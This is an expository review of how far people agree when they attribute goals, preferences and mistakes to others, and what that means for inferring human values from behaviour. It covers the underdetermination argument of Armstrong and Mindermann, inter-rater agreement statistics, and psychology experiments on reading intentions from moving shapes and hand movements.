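# How far people agree when they attribute intentions and preferences to others

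## The claim that people read each other alike, and how agreement is measured

People explain each other's behavior in terms of desires and beliefs. When a man runs toward a bus stop, anyone watching assumes he wants to catch the bus. If he runs past it, they may decide that he wants something else or that he misread the sign. Psychologists call the ability to make such judgments theory of mind. The observer is the person who judges, the target is the person or agent whose behavior the observer interprets, and an attribution is the judgment that the target has a particular goal, preference or belief, or has made a mistake.

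How often two observers attribute the same intentions or preferences to a person matters in several settings. A relative who decides for an unconscious patient has to infer wishes that the patient may never have stated. Companies train language models on people's opinions about which of two answers is better. Some researchers also hope to teach machines human values by having them interpret people as people interpret each other. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes doing this with Bayesian models of theory of mind, which work backward from what people do to the beliefs and desires that probably lie behind it. The models would infer a person's values from their behavior and from their other values.

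One argument for this route starts from the empirical claim that people largely agree when they attribute intentions and preferences to others. This claim matters because a negative result limits what can be inferred from behavior alone.

### Why behavior does not settle what someone wants

The usual technique for inferring values from behavior is inverse reinforcement learning. A program observes a person's actions and searches for a reward function, a rule that gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person values it. This requires an assumption about how well the person chooses. Most methods assume that people pick the best action, or that they pick it most often and otherwise err at random. But people err systematically, so the program also has to infer the pattern of their errors to find the reward function.

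Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what such a program can learn if it starts with no assumption about the person's rationality. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. They assume the program knows π perfectly, so further observation could add nothing. Every pair with p(R) = π then fits the evidence perfectly.

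Too many pairs of planner and reward fit the same behavior π. Any planner p has an opposite planner −p, which does with each reward what p would do with the negative of that reward: (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p(R) = π, then the opposite planner with the opposite reward also produces π, because (−p)(−R) = p(R). For example, a woman who wants money and is perfectly good at getting it acts, in every situation, exactly like a woman who wants to be rid of money and is perfectly bad at losing it.

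Other odd pairs also fit. The woman may want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or she may want, at each moment, only to do exactly what she does. In fact, any reward fits any policy π, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π regardless. This matters for a machine that acts on a guess about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine the result with an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward consistent with everything it has seen makes its conduct fall short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

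Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, does not clearly favor "wants money and is good at getting it" over its mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that can already produce π needs only a little more code to produce the "fixed routine" pair or the "wants to do what she does" pair, so these are among the simplest candidates. Flipping both signs also adds almost no code, so a pair and its mirror image are about equally simple.

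The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would find sensible is more complex than the odd ones. They support this with qualitative arguments, such as how much detail a full account of human bias would need. The conjecture is open to doubt, because a sensible account can be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior. A similar worry would apply to physics, where "the law is that exactly these events happen" also fits every observation. The sign flip creates the problem even if the conjecture is false.

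Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is improbable, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet the call fits both. An onlooker would normally settle the question by watching Alice on other occasions, for instance when she knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this works in practice, but only because people already make a great many assumptions when they interpret each other's behavior.

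### Shared assumptions, and two ways to rely on them

People constantly distinguish what others want from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann remark at the end of their paper that these judgments often correlate from one person to another. Their theorem applies to human observers as well as programs, so if observers agree, they must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct.

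The inference seems sound, but it applies only to the cases where people agree. The claim is that they "often" do, but the paper does not measure how often. If observers agree on four cases in five, they share assumptions that cover those cases, but the theorem still leaves the remaining cases open.

Armstrong later turned the remark into an explicit assumption for value learning: if H and G are both human, then G's model of H's preferences and rationality is informative about H's preferences and rationality. He argues that people evolved much the same mental machinery for judging others and also use it on themselves, so self-assessments and outside assessments should roughly match. His examples are easy cases, such as inferring that somebody who goes red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2*, he claims that there is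 an approximate "what humans want" on which most people can agree, at least in typical environments.

Armstrong concedes that the match is imperfect and that it varies between cultures, between individuals and within one individual. His earlier paper with Mindermann lists evidence of this variation. American and Indian observers explained the same behavior differently. Participants in a study of risky choices disagreed about which choice was rational, and some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's reports of their own values shifted with the order of the questions. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong gives anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences what people will pay, as an example of a bias that almost everyone recognizes. But he also says there that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies in human values very differently.

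*How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* uses a thought experiment to show how one of these assumptions looks from outside. An alien visitor notices that people say some things in public, with strong emotion, and other things calmly in private. Her own species is sincere in public, so she concludes that humans are too. Human behavior seems to confirm this, because people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and behave toward them as the public praise would suggest. Anyone who calmly takes her aside to correct her is using the kind of speech she has learned to discount. Armstrong expected his readers to side with private, calm speech, at least as a first approximation. One reader disputed this assumption, which was supposed to separate humans from the alien. He said it did not fit how he understood himself or many people around him, since people also use excitement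 to express what they would otherwise hold back.

A deeper objection is that preferences are ordinary facts and need no special assumption. In the comments on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, the commenter Veedrac compares preferences to temperature. We can assign higher numbers to hotter things or to colder ones, and the mathematics allows either, but some things really are hotter than others. Veedrac argues that a reward function is likewise only a mapping, and that being free to choose among mappings does not make the underlying preference subjective. Armstrong answers that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us. He holds that saying someone has preferences means taking a stance toward that person, and that this feels like plain observation because humans instinctively take the same stance.

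Another commenter, replying to the post on anthropomorphism, thinks labeled examples would be enough. A new factory worker learns what it means for a machine to be "flooping" by standing next to a colleague who uses the word, and aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way, including the edge cases. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because people still have to supply the labels. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labeled examples let an algorithm make proper use of everything else humans have written about preferences. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that the algorithm goes wrong on cases the labels don't cover. People need to agree only about clear cases if a few labels are enough, but they must also agree about unclear cases if the labels have to cover those.

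This leaves two ways to rely on shared judgments. On the weak reading, agreement is evidence of what the target wants. Observers can be wrong about this, but an attribution is more credible when they converge on it. Armstrong's word "informative" requires only this reading. On the strong reading, what the target wants just is what observers would jointly attribute to it, and there is no other sense in which it wants anything.

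In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong draws a closely related distinction between procedures that estimate values and procedures that define them. Estimating applies to questions like whether a teapot orbits the sun between Earth and Mars, which has an answer even if nobody ever looks. Defining is needed for questions like whether Argentina properly beat England in 1986, with a goal that Maradona scored with his hand. The answer depends on what one means by winning, and no further fact will decide it. Armstrong thinks most proposals for learning values define them but are presented as estimating them. This brings him closer to the strong reading, though he does not consider pooled human opinion a satisfactory definition. He expects that learning from a large set of human statements would fail badly in unusual cases.

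What a given level of agreement means depends on whether agreement is treated as evidence of a person's intention or preference, or as the definition of it. Moderate agreement may be useful as evidence, provided that observers do not all make the same mistake. But if agreement is the definition, the intention or preference is undefined wherever observers disagree.

### Agreement between individuals

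Suppose two observers watch 100 short films in which somebody knocks over a cup, and decide for each film whether the person did it on purpose or by accident. If their answers match on 70 films, their observed agreement is 70%. This sounds respectable, but two people tossing coins would match on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With Aₒ for observed agreement and Aₑ for the agreement to expect by chance,

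κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ).

With two equally common answers, Aₑ is 0.5 and κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so the observers achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

Chance agreement depends on how often each observer uses each answer. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives a case in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information and also match on 70, but one uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times. Chance agreement is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa drops to about 0.35. Lopsided answers have a much larger effect. If both people put 95% of the items in one of the two categories, they will match on 90.5% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly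 worse than chance. Attributions of intention are often lopsided in this way. Most spilled cups are accidents, for example, so two observers may agree about a high percentage of spills only because both know how common accidents are.

With more than two observers, the usual method is to count the pairs who agree. Suppose seven of ten observers say "on purpose" and three say "by accident". The ten form 45 pairs, of which 24 agree (21 among the seven and 3 among the three), so a 70% majority gives only 53% pairwise agreement. In a large crowd where a share m gives one answer and the rest give the other, two random observers agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². The table applies this formula to a set of questions that all have the same size of majority, with "yes" the majority answer on half of them and "no" on the other half.

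| Split on each question | Pairwise agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 52% | 0.04 |
| 70 to 30 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 80 to 20 | 68% | 0.36 |
| 90 to 10 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 95 to 5 | 90.5% | 0.81 |

Many attributions are matters of degree, such as how much somebody wanted a thing or how much blame they deserve, and Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement on these. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can weight disagreements by size. With squared distances on a five-point scale, for example, ratings of 4 and 5 count as a disagreement of 1, while ratings of 1 and 5 count as 16. For unordered categories and large samples, alpha nearly equals the version of kappa for many observers.

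No mathematical rule determines what value is high enough. According to Artstein's *Inter-annotator Agreement* (2017), computational linguists have settled on treating values above 0.8 as reliable, and they accept somewhat lower values in certain circumstances. For two-way questions whose answers are evenly split overall, a value of 0.8 requires pairs of people to agree 90% of the time, which happens when about 95% of people give the same answer on every question. The convention comes from labeling tasks in which people follow written guidelines. Observers in daily life have no guidelines, so 0.8 is a demanding standard for them, but it is fair if their answers are to serve as training data or as a definition.

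A single overall agreement figure can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of cases. Artstein imagines two people who guess the weights of elephants and mice. Neither can tell a heavy elephant from a light one, or a heavy mouse from a light one, so within each species they agree at about chance level. When the two species are analyzed together, agreement is nearly perfect, because both people know that elephants outweigh mice. The same can happen with real data. Four raters judged how coherent a computer character's replies were, and reached an overall alpha of 0.786. Alpha was 0.794 for replies that addressed the question, but only 0.097 for evasive replies, which made up about half of the total. Similarly, nearly everyone will agree that the red-faced man who throws a punch is angrier than a man reading a newspaper, but this reveals little about whether they would agree on which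 of two irritable colleagues bears a grudge.

### Stable averages and divided individuals

Many studies of attribution report a group's average answer and its reliability, meaning how reproducible that average is. This reliability can be high even when individuals hardly agree.

Think of each observer's rating as a part that all observers share plus a part peculiar to that observer. Let r be the proportion of the variance in ratings that comes from the shared part. It is the reliability of a single observer, and also the correlation to expect between two observers' ratings. When n observers contribute to an average, the shared part stays as it is and the variance of the peculiar part shrinks to 1/n of its former size. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/n), which rearranges to the Spearman-Brown formula:

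reliability of the average = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

If r = 0.2, knowing one person's ratings helps very little in predicting another's. Yet the formula gives 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83, for 20 observers, and 0.96 for 100. Individual observers don't agree any more than before. The figure rises because averaging cancels their idiosyncrasies and leaves the weak tendency they share.

The top row of the table shows that a panel's average can be reliable even when its members barely agree beyond chance. On every question, 60% of the crowd give one answer and 40% the other, and chance-corrected agreement between individuals is 0.04. Yet the average of 100 observers has a reliability of about 0.81, and a fresh panel of 100 would produce the same majority answer more than 95% of the time. A researcher who looked only at the panels would report a robust human judgment, even though pairs of people disagree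 on almost half of the questions.

Averaging is appropriate when observers judge the same fact and differ only through random error, because it removes that error, and the weak reading needs little else. But the formula does not separate random error from considered disagreement. The average is the same whether the 40% were careless or would keep their answer on reflection because they make different assumptions about what people are like. The formula also does not detect an error that everyone makes, since a common prejudice counts as part of what observers share and so raises the reliability.

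The result also holds only for the population that supplied the observers. If 80% of one community and 20% of another read a remark as an insult, repeated samples from either community will reliably give that community's figure. Samples drawn equally from both will give 50% just as reliably, although that figure describes neither community.

### From agreement to accuracy

Accuracy is how often attributions match an independent criterion, such as the target's own report or the goal that an experimenter gave the target. Agreement puts a limit on it. If a question has one right answer and two observers differ, at least one of them is wrong. So on questions where they agree, at most two of their two answers are right, and where they differ, at most one is. With A for the share of questions on which they agree, their mean accuracy can be no higher than

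(2A + (1 − A)) / 2 = (1 + A) / 2.

Two observers who agree 70% of the time have an average accuracy of at most 85%. The limit can be tighter for a crowd. If 70% give one answer and 30% give another, no more than 70% can be right, whereas the pairwise formula would allow 79%, because pairwise agreement (A) is 0.58. These limits can be calculated without knowing the right answers, so they are useful when nobody can check what the target intended or preferred.

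Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. When two people answer a two-way question differently, exactly one of them is right. If A is the rate of agreement between pairs, mean accuracy must therefore lie between (1 − A)/2 and (1 + A)/2. This range widens as agreement rises, from 15% to 85% at 70% agreement, to 0% to 100% at full agreement.

Whether agreement is evidence of accuracy depends on whether observers make the same mistakes. Suppose two observers each answer 80% of two-way questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they always err on the same questions, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time, so the second opinion adds nothing. Artstein and Poesio make the same point about witnesses, who can share a prejudice and be wrong together.

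This is a serious concern for attributions because, if people agree by using the same mental machinery, as Armstrong's evolutionary explanation holds, they will also tend to make the same errors. He gives the example of people attributing motives to the wind, the weather, the stars and the stock market. Observers may agree that a storm is angry even though it isn't. He expects the same machinery to fail on an alien species, and it sometimes fails on other humans.

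On the strong reading, the ceiling still follows arithmetically, but it loses its meaning because the observers' joint verdict is right by definition and anyone in the minority is therefore wrong. No evidence from outside the observers could then show that they were all mistaken.

### Four tests for a standard

Before anyone uses people's attributions as a standard for inferring values, the attributions ought to pass four tests.

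- Individuals agree well above chance. The figure should come from pairs of people, with a correction for chance, and separately for easy and hard cases. A reliable average is no substitute.

- Groups agree with each other. If observers from different parties or countries each produce a stable answer and the answers differ, somebody has to choose whose observers count, and the attributions themselves cannot make that choice.

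- Answers are stable. The same observer should answer the same question in the same way next week, or when it comes in another order. This also limits agreement. If people's answers vary at random around settled tendencies, two observers cannot agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with themselves.

- Attributions match the target, where somebody can ask the target. It is the only one of the four that looks outside the observers, and its criterion is imperfect, since people mislead others about their wishes and change their own accounts of them. On the weak reading, a target who contradicts a confident and unanimous panel is strong evidence against the panel. On the strong reading the target is one more observer and can lose the vote, which is hard to accept when the question is whether a patient would have wanted the operation.

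## Goals read from moving shapes and hand movements

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film in which a big triangle, a small triangle and a circle move in and around a rectangle with a door. The film lasts two minutes, according to *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution* (2024), which recreated it in virtual reality. Viewers saw, for example, one triangle trying to catch the other. Psychologists have used similar films ever since to study how people attribute goals.

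The film of moving shapes is a poor test of whether people interpret others' intentions in the same way. A triangle has no real goal, so nobody can check a viewer's answer against one. Free descriptions are also hard to compare, because two viewers can tell similar stories in different words.

### Six intentions in a two-player game

In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) avoided both problems by having people move the shapes with assigned intentions and giving observers a fixed list of answers. Two players in separate rooms in Berlin each used a mouse to steer an arrowhead across an otherwise empty screen. The program gave the arrowheads momentum and a top speed, so they moved more like bodies than like cursors. In each 90-second round, the players acted out one of six interactions: chasing, fighting, courting, following, guarding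 a place against an invader, or playing.

Twelve other German adults then watched 40-second extracts from 24 of these rounds and chose among the six intentions. They were right 75% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

This figure measures accuracy, but the paper also tabulates the wrong answers, so we can estimate how often two observers agreed. The twelve observers gave 48 answers to the four chasing clips: 42 said chasing, three said playing, and following, guarding and fighting got one each. Of the 1,128 possible pairs of answers, 864 match, so pairwise agreement was about 0.77. The guarding clips got 47 answers because one observer missed a trial. Thirty said guarding, twelve said playing and five said something else, which gives 503 matches in 1,081 pairs, or about 0.465.

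| Intention | Correct answers | Most common wrong answer | Estimated pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | 88% | playing | 77% |
| Courting | 85% | playing | 77% |
| Following | 79% | chasing | 67% |
| Fighting | 69% | playing | 49% |
| Playing | 65% | chasing, fighting (equally often) | 46% |
| Guarding | 63% | playing | 47% |

Across all six intentions, two answers matched about 60% of the time. Chance agreement was about 17%, so chance-corrected agreement was roughly 0.52. This is far better than guessing but well below the 0.8 that computational linguists expect of reliable labels.

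These estimates are approximate because the table pools the four clips of each intention. If all twelve "playing" answers to the guarding clips came from the same clip, every observer gave the same wrong answer to that clip. If the twelve were spread evenly, three observers gave that answer on each clip and disagreed with the rest. The pooled counts are the same in both cases, so pooling tends to underestimate agreement on a single clip, and the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

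"Playing" accounts for 25 of the 69 wrong answers, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that this is because play uses movements from other activities. Observers never confused chasing with courting, although in both cases one party approaches the other. They had much more trouble telling whether a conflict was real or playful. That distinction matters for inferring what people value, because someone who is fighting wants very different things from someone who is playing at fighting.

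### The same clips in the Amazon

The players and the observers all lived in Berlin, so the players might have used signals that only Germans would understand. Barrett and colleagues therefore took a simpler version of the task to the Shuar, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The 23 Shuar adults had seen televisions and computers on visits to town but had hardly ever used a computer. They watched twelve 20-second clips of chasing, fighting, following and playing, with dots in place of the arrowheads. After each clip they chose between two intentions, one of them correct, so guessing would give 50% correct answers on average.

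On the same task, the Shuar chose correctly 79% of the time and 40 German adults 80%. Both groups made similar mistakes, most often choosing "playing" when it was wrong. The task was not trivial, since German children aged three to five scored only 60%.

This is good evidence that reading these clips does not depend on a shared culture, but weaker evidence of high agreement. Two observers who are each right on 80% of questions with two possible answers must agree on at least 60% of them, and will agree on 68% if their errors are independent. The samples were also small, so the study could easily have missed a true gap of about five points between the two populations. On fighting, the Germans scored 83% and the Shuar 71%, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

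### What choosing clear clips does to the result

The players in Berlin were paid to make their intentions easy to read. A third participant, the judge, watched each round from another room and guessed the intention. Whenever the judge was right, all three received one Deutschmark, then worth about 50 US cents. The researchers told the players to move in a way that outsiders could easily categorize, and the players learned after each round whether they had succeeded, so the task was closer to charades than to ordinary behavior.

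Ten groups produced 40 recordings of each intention. To remove ambiguous clips, Barrett and colleagues kept only the four that judges had identified most accurately in preliminary tests. The 75% figure therefore applies to the clearest tenth of the recordings, all made by people who were trying to convey the intention clearly.

In an earlier version of the game, by three of the same researchers, observers were right only 49% of the time. The researchers had told players how to carry out each intention, for instance to chase by moving quickly to intercept the other player, and did not pay them for being understood. Because the instructions and the payment changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise from 49% to 75%. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other five intentions, two observers will agree on about 29% of clips at 49% accuracy and about 58% at 75%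 accuracy.

People seldom move to show strangers what they intend, and sometimes they move to hide it. But observers in daily life can also see faces, hear speech and know the setting, none of which the dots provide. Accuracy in daily life could therefore be higher or lower than 75%. That figure gives an idea of how well people read movement alone when the person moving cooperates.

Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of selection directly in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, using movements that nobody had performed for an audience. They filmed 17 people reaching for a bottle to pour or drink from it. The videos stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, and observers had to say whether the person was going to pour or drink. The movements did contain information about the intention, since a statistical classifier identified 92% of the intentions from 16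 measurements of the hand and wrist.

Observers did far worse, and how much worse depended on which movements they saw.

- With 100 movements chosen because they were typical of their intention, observers did slightly better than chance. They scored 0.61 on a measure that combines answers with confidence, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

- With all 256 movements from the same half of the recordings, a new group was right 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

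- With 100 movements from the other half, chosen because a model of earlier observers' answers predicted that people would read them correctly, a third group was right 68% of the time.

With the same bottle, task and people filmed, changing only the choice of clips moved the result from chance to 68%. A study that shows only readable movements can therefore make a weak ability look strong.

Observers in the experiment also partly shared their errors, because they relied on the same cues even where those cues misled them. The model was based on a few cues that observers seemed to use, such as how high the wrist was late in the reach. When observers saw all 256 movements, the model predicted fairly well which clips they would get right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.57. But the agreement was limited. When Cavallo and colleagues used the model to predict individual answers to the typical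 movements, it was right only 60% of the time, on a question with two options.

### Some people are harder to read than others

Agreement may also depend on whom people are watching. In *Doing It Your Way*, Koul, Cavallo and colleagues (2016) used a program to sort 461 movements of people reaching for a bottle by style, without giving it information about who made each movement. All but four movements fell into the same group as the same person's other movements with the same intention, so people seem to have their own ways of picking up a bottle.

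Observers could read the goal from only some of these styles. One style of reaching to pour made up 44% of the pouring clips, and observers gained no detectable information about the right answer from it. This held both when the alternative was drinking and when new observers had to choose between pouring and putting the bottle in a box. Observers also gained no detectable information from two of the three styles of reaching to drink, which together made up 60% of the drinking clips.

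This makes it hard to generalize from studies that film only a few people. *An action-observation method for studying social perception* (Liu and Enns, 2024) lists seven studies in which observers watched individuals perform a task, and six of them filmed between three and ten people. In one of these, twelve observers watching eight actors could tell cooperative from competitive reaching, but observers in another study could not tell whether a person was reaching for something to eat it or to put it down. Koul and colleagues suggest that such conflicts arise partly because some studies happened to film more readable people than others.

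In *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) asked 97 British and Japanese adults, about half of them autistic, to act out six words, including teasing, arguing and following, by moving two triangles on a touchscreen. Months later the participants watched 144 of these animations and rated how well each word fitted. The researchers drew the clips pseudo-randomly from each group of makers, without selecting for clarity.

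The score for a clip was the rating of the right word minus the average rating of the other five, so 100 was perfect and zero meant the observer could not tell the words apart. British non-autistic adults scored only about 16 when they watched British autistic adults' clips of mental interactions such as teasing. Across all six words, they scored about nine points lower on clips by autistic makers than on clips by non-autistic makers. British autistic observers did not clearly do better with either group's clips. In Japan, scores were higher overall and did not detectably differ by who had made the clip. Schuster and colleagues doubt that the higher scores reflect a generally better ability to read minds. They point out that Japanese culture is full of objects with human features, which may make moving triangles easier to interpret.

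The British result matters for any attempt to infer values from behavior. If a majority of observers misreads a minority of targets, the observers may still agree with each other, and they then misread the same people every time.

### Movements meant as messages

People also have to decide whether a movement is meant for someone else. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes that observers see a movement as a message when it quickly becomes clear that it serves no practical purpose. The movement may be one that people rarely make when handling objects, or it may repeat without changing anything.

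To test this, they filmed a woman who paused while stirring a bowl to make a practical movement, such as wiping her hands. In other versions, she made a similar movement in an odd position or repeated the practical movement three times. Observers saw a practical version next to an odd or repeated one and said which video showed her communicating. The table gives the share of trials on which they chose the odd or repeated movement, as the theory predicts they would.

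| Observers | Odd movement | Repeated movement |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon | 56–58% | 61–63% |
| Residents of San Borja, a nearby market town | 61% | 76% |
| Students in the United States | 84% | 91% |

All three groups leaned the same way, and each group's tendency was statistically reliable. But with a 56% majority, two Tsimane' observers would agree only 51% of the time, and with a 63% majority, 53% of the time. For the American students, the corresponding rates of agreement are 73% and 83%. These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the woman was following instructions and wasn't sending anyone a message.

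The Tsimane' may still see a difference between the movements. Royka and colleagues warn that people in different places may have understood the task differently, and their next experiment supports this. They showed observers one video at a time and asked whether somebody else was in the room. When the movement was both odd and repeated, Tsimane' observers said yes on 79% of trials and Americans on 95%. This gap is smaller than in the earlier experiment, but the movement was also more striking. The researchers excluded another 26 Tsimane' participants and five Americans because they gave the same answer to every video.

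The Shuar matched the Germans, while the Tsimane' fell well short of the Americans. This is probably partly because Barrett and colleagues used the clearest recordings of familiar activities, whereas Royka and colleagues used unfamiliar gestures and asked about a subtler distinction.

### Group averages and individual observers

Recent studies of animations use many more observers. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated animations in which two simulated agents move and push objects in a space with obstacles. Each agent has one of 36 goals, such as bringing a particular object to a particular corner or keeping the other agent from doing so. The agents pursue these goals without trying to display them. Two hundred people judged the agents' goals and whether their relationship was friendly, neutral or hostile, with 20 people judging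 each of 100 clips.

Ying and colleagues repeatedly split the observers at random into two halves and correlated the halves' average answers. The correlation was 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relations, and they conclude that participants largely shared the same interpretations. But each average came from about ten people. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse gives a correlation between two single observers of roughly 0.53 for goals and 0.71 for relations. Individual observers therefore agreed a good deal, but much less than the group averages did.

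Observers identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relations correctly, so pairs of them must have agreed on at least 56% of goals and 78% of relations. They found it easier to tell whether two agents were friends than exactly what each was trying to do.

The study also offers an explanation of why people agree. Its model uses inverse planning, which infers a goal by finding the one that would make the observed actions a sensible plan. (Other researchers apply the same idea to moves in puzzle games.) The model simulates what the agents would do under different combinations of goals, relations and physical strengths, and gives more weight to the combinations that best reproduce the clip. It was about as accurate as people in most kinds of scene, though it did worse when two agents wanted the same object in different places. A version without the physics matched people's judgments less well.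 These results support the idea that observers share assumptions about sensible conduct, and suggest that they also share assumptions about what bodies can do.

In *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach to Barrett and colleagues and made their clips ambiguous on purpose. They argue that earlier researchers mostly made animations that were obviously social or obviously not, which leaves little room for people to differ. Their clips showed two dots that were meant to be children in a park. In one experiment, 312 people rated whether one dot was chasing the other or the two were moving independently, while the researchers varied how directly the pursuer headed for its target. In another, 319 people rated whether the dots were playing or fighting, while the researchers varied how fast they charged at each other.

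Nearly everyone saw more direct pursuit as more like chasing and faster charges as more like fighting. But people switched from one interpretation to the other at different points, so at the same speed one person saw a game and another saw a fight. Eleven of the 312 people leaned toward seeing a chase even when the pursuit was least direct.

Most participants came back one or two months later and rated new clips. Their own earlier ratings generally predicted their new ones better than the average of everyone else's ratings did. The advantage was modest, and in one of the four comparisons it fell just short of statistical significance. The disagreement was therefore not all random error, and some observers have a consistently lower threshold for seeing a fight.

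Some of this stability may come from how people use a rating scale. People who used a wide range of ratings for chasing also tended to do so for fighting, perhaps because they were more willing to give extreme answers. But Varrier and colleagues found that the point at which a person's ratings cross the middle of the scale was also moderately stable, and avoiding extremes does not by itself change that point.

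## Telling a mistake from a preference

Many of the observers described so far only had to name a goal, such as chasing, fleeing, playing or fighting. In ordinary life people also fail at what they try to do, so an observer has to judge both what someone wanted and where they went wrong. A woman who walks to the bus stop, pats her pockets and turns back has probably forgotten her keys and still wants to go out, but she may have changed her mind.

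### Inverse planning, step by step

Inverse planning is the standard formal account of how people make such judgments. The observer starts with a list of goals the target might have and gives each a starting probability. For each goal, the observer works out how somebody with that goal would probably act. When the target does something, the observer multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability that a person with that goal would do it, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols:

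P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The term P(actions | goal) contains a theory of how people plan. In most models the only errors are random, and the probability of an action is proportional to e^(αU), where U is the value the target can expect from that action. With α = 0 the target acts at random, and with a very large α the target almost always chooses the action with the highest expected value.

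Suppose a man prefers either a cafe or a donut shop, each with a starting probability of 50%, and values the place he prefers one unit more than the other. With α = 2, he moves toward the place he prefers 88% of the time. If he turns toward the cafe, the probability that he prefers it rises from 50% to 88%. If he then turns in at the donut shop, that probability falls back to 50%. The model can explain the two moves only by treating one of them as a random error. A human onlooker might say that he meant to go to the cafe and gave in to temptation. A program can reach that conclusion only if someone builds in a theory of temptation, because it cannot infer one from behavior alone.

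### Slips and bad plans in two puzzles

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) builds three kinds of mistake into its simulated agent. The agent sometimes confuses its goal with a similar one. It plans only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again, so it can walk into a trap that more planning would have avoided. It also occasionally does something other than what it planned.

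They compared this model with people in two tasks. In the first, an agent moves through a maze to collect one of three colored gems, some behind locked doors. Each key works only once. In one clip, the agent uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without first collecting two more keys, as it should have, and gets stuck at the second door. Observers recognized that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although by then it could no longer reach it. A model that allows only random errors then shifted toward the yellow gem as the likely goal, because yellow was the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

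In the second task, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it stacked "paer", observers concluded that it was trying to spell "pear". The random-error model favored words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across all the clips, the full model's judgments correlated with the average human judgment at 0.87 in the gem puzzle and 0.86 in the word task. Alanqary and colleagues had tuned the model's settings to maximize this correlation, but the model also did well under most other settings. In the gem puzzle, simpler models did slightly better on clips where the agent took a few false steps and corrected itself. In the word task, the random-error model did well on clips with bad plans, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves.

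This is good evidence that people allow for error when they infer goals, but for three reasons it is weaker evidence that they agree with each other.

Observers chose the agent's goal from a fixed list, which partly determined what counted as a mistake before they began. They could not answer that the agent enjoyed opening doors or wanted to spell "paer". Because the list had five English words and "paer" was not among them, they had to treat the stack as an error or an unfinished step.

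The researchers paid observers according to how much probability they gave the true goal. They also excluded anyone who scored below a minimum or failed two or more comprehension checks, which left 18 of 20 people in the gem puzzle and 27 of 32 in the word task. Excluding careless guessers is sensible, but a score cannot distinguish them from people who consistently read the agent in an unusual way.

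Finally, averaging hides disagreement. Observers could select several gems if these seemed equally likely, and the researchers divided the probability evenly among them. If all 18 people select both red and yellow, the average is 50% for each gem. The average is the same if nine people select only red and nine select only yellow. A model that predicts 50% for each gem therefore fits both panels perfectly, even though the first agrees completely and the second is evenly split. Alanqary and colleagues list the inferences of individual people among the open questions.

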